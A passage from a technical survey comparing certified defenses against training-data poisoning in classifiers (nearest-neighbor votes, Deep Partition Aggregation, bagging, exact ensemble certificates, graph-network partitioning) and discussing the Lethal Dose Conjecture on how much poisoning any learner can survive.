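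The gain from limiting the size of each change also disappears quickly as larger changes are allowed. On MNIST without a trigger, the certified radius is much larger than that of plain bagging when a = 1, but nearly the same when a = 2. Label noise improved on plain bagging only for the two-class datasets. The best result there was a certified radius of 3.5% of the training set, on 1s and 7s. Rose and Oprea point out that the label is the only supervision signal, so adding noise to it is especially destructive.

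The framework is also faster than BagFlip when the attacker can change only a few features, because its computing time depends on the number of changed features rather than the total number of features. It allows different noise for labels and inputs, so it can certify robustness to false labels on ten-class data with black-and-white pixels, which BagFlip can't do.

The certificates in this section and the neighbor-vote rule cover different attackers:

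| Certificate | Changes to training inputs | False training labels | Trigger on the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN and rNN votes | unlimited, in a limited number of examples | covered | no limit proved |
| RAB | limited total length | not covered | no limit proved |
| BagFlip | limited features, in a limited number of examples | covered | limited features |
| f-divergence framework | limited size, in a limited number of examples | covered | limited size |

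The certified triggers are smaller than the white square in the kNN experiment. On a black corner of an MNIST image, a 5-by-5 white square changes 25 pixels and has a Euclidean length of 5. The backdoor experiments with BagFlip covered one changed pixel, and those with the f-divergence framework covered a length of 1 on MNIST. The kNN certificate allows the attacker to put the square, or anything else, into the training images, but only the experiment gives evidence that adding the square to the test image does no harm.

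## Comparison with partitioning and bagging

A nearest-neighbor classifier gets its votes from the training examples. Most learners, including deep networks, give a single answer, so a defender who wants votes has to train many models on different parts of the data. A poisoned example can then influence only the models trained on it. Partition aggregation trains one model on each disjoint part of the data, while bagging trains each model on a random sample.

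### How the ensembles work

In Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi presented at ICLR 2021, a hash function assigns each training example to one of, say, 1,000 partitions. One model trains on each partition, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. The hash must depend only on the example itself, and in the image experiments it is the sum of the pixel values. If the operator assigned examples in order of arrival instead, one insertion at the start would move every later example to a different partition and could corrupt every model.

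Each model must also be a fixed function of its partition, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. They also corrected the published training code they started from, because it scaled images by constants computed from the whole training set, and one poisoned image could have affected every model.

SS-DPA, the variant for label flips, relies on the attacker being unable to change the inputs. It sorts all the inputs without looking at their labels and assigns them to partitions in turn, so the partitions have equal size and a label flip never moves an example to another partition. Every model can use all the inputs but only the labels in its own partition. To save computation, Levine and Feizi learn features once from the unlabeled images and then train a small classifier for each partition.

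*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by training several models on each example. A poisoned example then corrupts more models, but the ensemble is also larger, and two poisoned examples may corrupt some of the same models.

Bagging draws s examples at random, with replacement, from the N training examples for each model. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Jia, Cao and Gong, certifies the vote over all possible samples. If an attacker modifies r training examples, a share 1 − (1 − r/N)ˢ of the samples contains a poisoned example. The prediction is safe if the winner's lead in vote share is more than twice this share. The bound on r is tight for a given lead, because for any larger r the winner would lose or tie under some learner with the same vote shares.

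The operator estimates the vote shares from about 1,000 models, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%, while the DPA certificate holds with certainty.

When few examples are poisoned, disjoint partitions are only slightly more likely than random samples to contain one. For 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per model and 200 label flips, Levine and Feizi find that at most 16.7% of the partitions contain a flipped label, compared with 15.4% of random samples. The difference grows with the number of flips, because more of them land in random samples that already contain one. 600 flips can put a flipped label in half the partitions, but it takes about 826 to reach half the random samples.

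Like the neighbor certificate, these certificates cover only changes to the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that their protection against backdoors assumes that a trigger on the test input fails without poisoned training data.

### The price of one poisoned example

The table compares the methods at typical settings.

| Method | Counts as one poisoned example | Votes it can change | Largest possible radius | Models to train | Guarantee |
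|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, linear learner | label flip | shifts the probability of every vote slightly | no fixed limit | one linear fit | certain |
| SS-DPA, 1,000 partitions | label flip | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | certain |
| DPA, 1,000 partitions | insertion or deletion | 1, or 2 for a modification | 500, or 250 modifications | 1,000 | certain |
| Bagging, samples of 100 from 60,000 | insertion, deletion or modification | about 1 in 600 | 393 modifications | 1,000 | 99.9% confidence |
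| kNN, k = 5,000 | insertion, deletion or modification | 1 | 2,499 | none | certain |
| rNN | insertion, deletion or modification | 1 | about half the examples within r | none | certain |

The bagging limit assumes that the operator certifies 10,000 test images with ten labels at once. If infinitely many models all agreed, the limit would be 414.

Modifying a training example can change two of DPA's votes, because the example may move to another partition, but it changes at most one vote in a neighbor classifier. In practice, a label flip corrupts only one DPA model, because Levine and Feizi's hash ignores the label and the example stays in its partition. Their theorem for DPA still counts a flip as two changes.

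The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Levine and Feizi write that bagging's certificates are smaller than theirs in the median. Their DPA ensemble with 3,000 partitions certifies half of the MNIST test images against 509 insertions or deletions, which means 254 modifications. In the plain-bagging run that Zhang and colleagues reported with samples of 100, 61.5% of the test images are certified against 318 modifications. The two ensembles are about equally accurate without an attack, at 93.4% and 94.5%. Putting the lead that bagging needs for 318 modifications into the formulas for the other attackers gives:

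| The attacker can only | DPA, half of test images | Bagging, 61.5% of test images |
|---|---|---|
| insert | 509 | about 360 |
| delete | 509 | about 1,030 |
| modify | 254 | 318 |

Deletions hurt bagging so little because every sample that the operator could draw after the attack could also have been drawn before it. The vote of the model trained on that sample was therefore already part of the original count. DPA's rule, by contrast, allows for a model switching its vote after any change to its partition, including a deletion.

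### Neighbor votes against ensembles

Jia and colleagues compared kNN and rNN with bagging and DPA on MNIST and CIFAR10. Every method trades accuracy for robustness, so they chose settings that gave all four about the same accuracy without an attack. On MNIST they kept k = 5,000 for kNN and used r = 4 for rNN, samples of 20 for bagging and 2,500 partitions for DPA. They report that with 1,000 arbitrarily poisoned examples, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's.

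DPA could not have scored above zero in this test, because a thousand modifications can corrupt 2,000 of the 2,500 models and even a unanimous vote withstands at most 625 modifications. A relative lead over zero is undefined, so rNN's lead over DPA must be in percentage points. rNN's certified accuracy must therefore have been 40.8%, and bagging's 17.9%.

The vote each method needs at this poisoning size explains much of the result:

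- kNN needs a lead of 40% of the votes.
- Bagging needs a lead of 57%, since 28.5% of samples of 20 contain a poisoned example.
- DPA would need a lead of 160%.

Matching the accuracy makes the comparison fairer than one between default settings, but several features of the design favor the neighbor methods.

The rNN result includes joint certification, which the baselines did not have. If the 15.1% gain from joint certification is also in percentage points, rNN would reach 25.7% when certified one input at a time, less than eight points above bagging. The collective certificates that Chen and colleagues later developed for ensembles gained at most about three points, so they would probably narrow the gap only slightly.

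The comparison counts modified training examples, which is the worst case for DPA. If the attacker could only insert examples, DPA with 2,500 partitions could certify robustness to as many as 1,250 poisoned examples.

The CIFAR10 comparison is also at a low accuracy, since the matched DPA ensemble had 500 partitions. Levine and Feizi's DPA ensembles classify 55.7% of the test images correctly with 250 partitions and 44.5% with 1,000, so the matched accuracy was probably around 50%. DPA reaches 70.2% with 50 partitions, and an operator who needs that accuracy would have to compare the methods at different settings. Wang and colleagues also observe that the neighbor methods tolerate much more poisoning than DPA when the required clean accuracy is low.

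DPA with 500 partitions can certify at most 125 modifications, and bagging with the matched samples of 300 can certify at most about 115. The neighbor vote with k = 5,000 can certify up to 2,499. Both baselines therefore have zero certified accuracy on CIFAR10 beyond 125 poisoned examples, whatever their models predict.

The features may also have given kNN and rNN an advantage. Jia and colleagues found that edge histograms (HOG) improve certified accuracy, but they don't say whether the baselines used them. They tried CLIP features only with kNN and rNN, and they left pretrained models out of this comparison, although pretraining had improved bagging's certified accuracy in earlier work by Jia, Cao and Gong.

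The neighbor-based ensemble of Wang and colleagues is a version of DPA that uses the same information as kNN and rNN. Each of its models is an rNN classifier on HOG features, trained on one partition, and casts no vote if that partition contains no example within distance r of the test image. This ensemble is about as robust as kNN and rNN on CIFAR-10, so the neighbor methods' lead there came mostly from their features and distance rule, which make good use of a small amount of data, rather than from a better way of counting votes.

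### Label smoothing against SS-DPA

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA certifies half of the test images against 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Both defenses assume the same attacker, count flips in the same way and start from SimCLR features learned without labels. SS-DPA is also more accurate. It classifies 89.0% of test images correctly before any attack, while the smoothed classifier at its best noise rate certifies 71.8% against a single flip.

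Part of the gap comes from the loose KL formula, but the tight bound could at most about double 175, to only 350. SS-DPA needs more computation to achieve its result, since training 1,000 models takes about five and a half hours on one GPU, not counting the time spent on the features.

SS-DPA's radius is sometimes limited by the number of partitions and not by the models:

| CIFAR-10 | Partitions | Limit | Median radius | Ensemble accuracy | Average accuracy of one model |
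|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-DPA | 50 | 25 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| SS-DPA | 250 | 125 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| SS-DPA | 1,000 | 500 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
| DPA | 50 | 25 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| DPA | 250 | 125 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| DPA | 1,000 | 500 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

With SimCLR features, a model needs very few labels. At 1,000 partitions, each model is trained on 50, about five per category, and still classifies three quarters of the test images correctly. The DPA models have to learn their features from the images in their own partition, so their accuracy drops quickly as the data is split. The difference between 392 flips and nine insertions or deletions therefore comes mainly from having inputs the attacker can't change.

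The comparison on full MNIST is less fair. SS-DPA certifies half of the test images against 645 flips, while label smoothing certifies most of them against fewer than 200. But SS-DPA uses features from a network trained to recognize rotations of the training images, while Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 components from independent component analysis for label smoothing. Their classifier is below 60% accuracy even without an attack, so the gap reflects the features more than the certificates.

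On MNIST 1/7, Levine and Feizi certify 95.5% of the test images against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. They first sort the images into two clusters without using the labels, then give each of the 13,007 training labels its own partition. Each label votes on which cluster contains the 1s. Every test image depends on this one vote, so they all have the same radius. Rosenfeld and colleagues certify 63.8% at 2,000 flips, but their learner did not use clusters. Once the clusters are right, the labels only have to determine which one contains the 1s, so almost half of them can be false.

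Comparisons under unequal threat models can also make smoothing look worse than it is. Jia, Cao and Gong report 91.1% certified accuracy on full MNIST against 100 poisoned examples, and zero for Rosenfeld and colleagues' label smoothing on the easier 1/7 task. The attacker in this comparison can change whole examples, which label smoothing was not designed to cover. Against 100 label flips, label smoothing has 89.2% certified accuracy on the 1/7 task.

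### Exact counts inside an ensemble

With few partitions, the vote-gap rule can badly understate an ensemble's tolerance to label flips, because changing one model's vote may take many flips. EnsembleCert, the ensemble method from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, uses the number of flips it actually takes to change each model's vote.

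Suppose seven of ten models vote "spam" and three vote "not spam", and ties go to "not spam". The attacker has to change two votes to change the result. If the two weakest "spam" models would switch after six and nine flips, the attacker needs 15 flips, so the certificate covers 14. The vote-gap rule certifies only one flip.

With more than two labels, the attacker has several options for each model, since moving its vote to a third label may take fewer flips than moving it to the rival. EnsembleCert picks one option per model, which can be to leave the vote unchanged, to close the gap with the fewest total flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. For each rival label, solving it takes time proportional to the square of the number of partitions.

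Mohgaonkar and colleagues get the flip counts for infinitely wide networks from ScaLabelCert, their exact method for single models. They also tested finite networks and smoothed linear classifiers, using existing lower bounds on the flip counts. In every case, the new certificate was much larger than the one from the vote-gap rule for small and medium numbers of partitions. As the number of partitions grows, each partition gets smaller, a single flip is more likely to change a model, and the two certificates converge.

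#### Ten partitions against a thousand

On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with a penalty of λ = 100 certifies a median of 219 flips with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the medians are 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. The ensemble with fewer models also takes much less computation to train.

These medians are not directly comparable with SS-DPA's 392, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified test images, while Levine and Feizi count every test image, which makes a given median harder to reach. Even with the easier measure, 219 is well below 392. The ensembles of ten and 1,000 partitions use the same kernel learner with the same penalty, so comparing them doesn't show that ten partitions beat the best published ensemble of 1,000.

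#### Why one model can beat an ensemble

In tests by Mohgaonkar and colleagues with kernel SVMs, kernel regression and smoothed linear regression, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same type. A simple vote suggests why. Suppose 1,000 labels with equal weight all say "spam", and a tie counts as a loss, both within each model and among the models. An attacker must flip 500 labels to defeat a single model that uses them all. If the labels are split evenly among 10 models, the attacker needs only 250 flips, 50 in each of five models.

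| Partitions | Labels per model | Exact radius | Vote-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 499 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 249 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 249 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 499 | 499 |

To overturn the single model, the attacker has to flip half of all labels. With ten partitions, the attacker only has to flip half the labels in half the partitions, which takes 250 flips. Similarly, a party can win an election with districts by winning narrow majorities in just over half of them. If the models differ in strength, the attacker can also target the weakest ones.

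The middle rows match the results of Mohgaonkar and colleagues for SVMs on CIFAR-10 and MNIST 1/7, where the median radius hardly changed with the number of partitions until it reached the radius given by the vote-gap rule. On full MNIST, the median radius fell sharply at first and then leveled off.

Partitioning can still help a fragile learner. When λ is very small, the median radius of kernel regression initially grows with the number of partitions. Weakly penalized regression can give a few training examples very large weights, so flipping the label of one of them may change the prediction. In an ensemble, each of these examples affects only one vote.

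For smoothed linear regression, a larger certificate for the single model does not prove that it is more robust than the ensemble, because both certificates are lower bounds. The single model may only be easier to certify.

No practical exact certificate exists for a single ordinary deep network on data of this size. DPA works with any learner, and its rule uses only the votes, so partitioning remains the more general method.

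### When there are too few labels to split

Partitioning also requires enough labeled data for each partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows this on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers with seven topics. If 40% of the papers have labels, 281 partitions leave an average of four labels in each, and a model trained on four labels misses at least three topics. Even with 80 partitions, the ensemble's accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 78.8% for one graph network trained on all the labels.

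An ensemble can certify at most half as many label flips as it has partitions, so 281 models can certify at most 140 flips and 80 models at most 40. A large radius therefore requires many partitions, which leaves fewer labels for each model. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 partitions leave 50 labels per model.

The paper's remedy, ST-GPA, gives each model extra, guessed labels. It spreads the few labels in one partition along the links of the graph to neighboring papers, trains a model on the original and guessed labels, and adds the model's most confident predictions as further labels. The only labels used for these guesses are those in the partition, so one false label still corrupts only one model and the vote-gap rule still holds. All models can use the inputs and links, since the attacker can change only labels.

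When the attacker can also change links, the defender has to divide the links among the models too. Beyond about 50 partitions, almost no links remain in each part, so the graph network behaves like an ordinary network that ignores links. It is then perfectly robust to false links, but it also loses the information in the links. ST-GPA predicts the missing links. Gosch, Chen and colleagues report consistent gains over plain partitioning, against both false labels and false links, on several datasets.

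### How much poisoning any learner can survive

The comparisons so far depend on particular learners and features. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi, no learner can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples. N is the size of the training set, and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the test input. In the formal version, the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can reduce the chance of predicting the right label to that of random guessing.

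Wang and colleagues offer proofs for three kinds of task:

| Task | Clean examples needed | Poisoned examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Match k perfect clusters to k labels | order k | order N/k |
| Memorize the labels of m unrelated inputs | order m | order N/m |
| Separate k bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes | at least order k/Δ | order ΔN/k |

In the last row, Δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much closer the test input is to the nearest class center than to the next nearest.

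Two general results explain the pattern. Suppose two possible data sources call for different predictions, and let δ be the total variation distance between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With n examples, a learner's chance of giving a particular answer can differ between the sources by at most nδ, so a reliable learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples. An attacker can make a training set of N examples from one source look exactly like one from the other by changing about δN of them. If n ≈ 1/δ examples are enough for the learner, the attacker needs to change only about N/n.

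#### A gap in the Gaussian case

The condition in that last step holds for clusters and memorization, where one relevant example can reveal the answer. It fails for Gaussian classes whose centers are almost equally far from the test input. The following argument is not in the paper.

Suppose the data has one feature, and examples labeled A and B have averages of 1 and 1.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The right label for a test input at 0 is A, because its center is closer. Comparing the two class averages in 400 clean examples gives the right answer 84% of the time. With N = 1,000,000 training examples and n = 400, N/n is 2,500. But a learner that compares the class medians still gives the right answer after up to about 40,000 insertions or deletions, because each one moves a median only slightly.

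If the average of B is 1.01 instead, the learner needs 40,000 clean examples and N/n falls to 25, while the median learner tolerates about 4,000 changes. That is 160 times N/n, compared with 16 times in the first case. The ratio grows as the classes get closer, so no constant factor makes the conjecture true for all Gaussian tasks. The proof gives a lower limit on n, and the conjecture would also need a matching upper limit.

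#### What the conjecture implies for each method

If the conjecture holds for a task, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defense. When a learner needs n clean examples, DPA can split N training examples evenly among N/n models. If the winning label leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certificate covers a number of insertions or deletions proportional to N/n. With N = 50,000, n = 500 and a lead of half the votes, there are 100 models and the certificate covers 25 insertions or deletions. Bagging with samples of n examples tolerates a number of the same order.

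A better defense then requires a learner that makes better use of data. Wang and colleagues changed only the data augmentation, the random alterations of training images that let a network learn more from each one. On CIFAR-10, the new models matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data. This allowed twice as many partitions, and DPA tolerated about twice as much poisoning at similar certified accuracy. On a set of German traffic signs, the new models needed a quarter to a third of the data, and DPA tolerated more than three times as much poisoning.

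But the best partition size can be smaller than the number of examples a reliable model needs, as the Gaussian example also suggests. On MNIST, SS-DPA models trained with 50 labels each are right 80.8% of the time, and the ensemble certifies a median of 485 label flips. With 20 labels each, the models are right 57.7% of the time, but the larger ensemble certifies a median of 645. An ensemble of many weak models can tolerate more poisoning than one with fewer, stronger models. A nearest-neighbor classifier is the extreme case, with one vote per training example.

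The conjecture implies that neighbor votes can clearly outperform DPA only by using a learner that needs less data. The experiment with rNN models inside DPA is consistent with this, since the lead disappeared once DPA used the same learner. Because the conjecture ignores constant factors, it can't be used to choose between a single model and an ensemble when they differ by a factor of two, as in the example of 1,000 equal votes.

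When attackers can only flip labels, the limit still holds for the task with perfect clusters, but not automatically for other tasks. Swapping the labels of two clusters takes about 2N/k flips and makes any learner that relies on the labels swap its answers too. For ten equal classes and 50,000 examples, that is 10,000 flips, far more than the 392 flips that SS-DPA certifies for half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Better certificates may therefore be possible, although real features don't form perfect clusters.

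Like pointwise certified accuracy, the conjecture treats each test input separately, so it may overestimate how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, as *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues.
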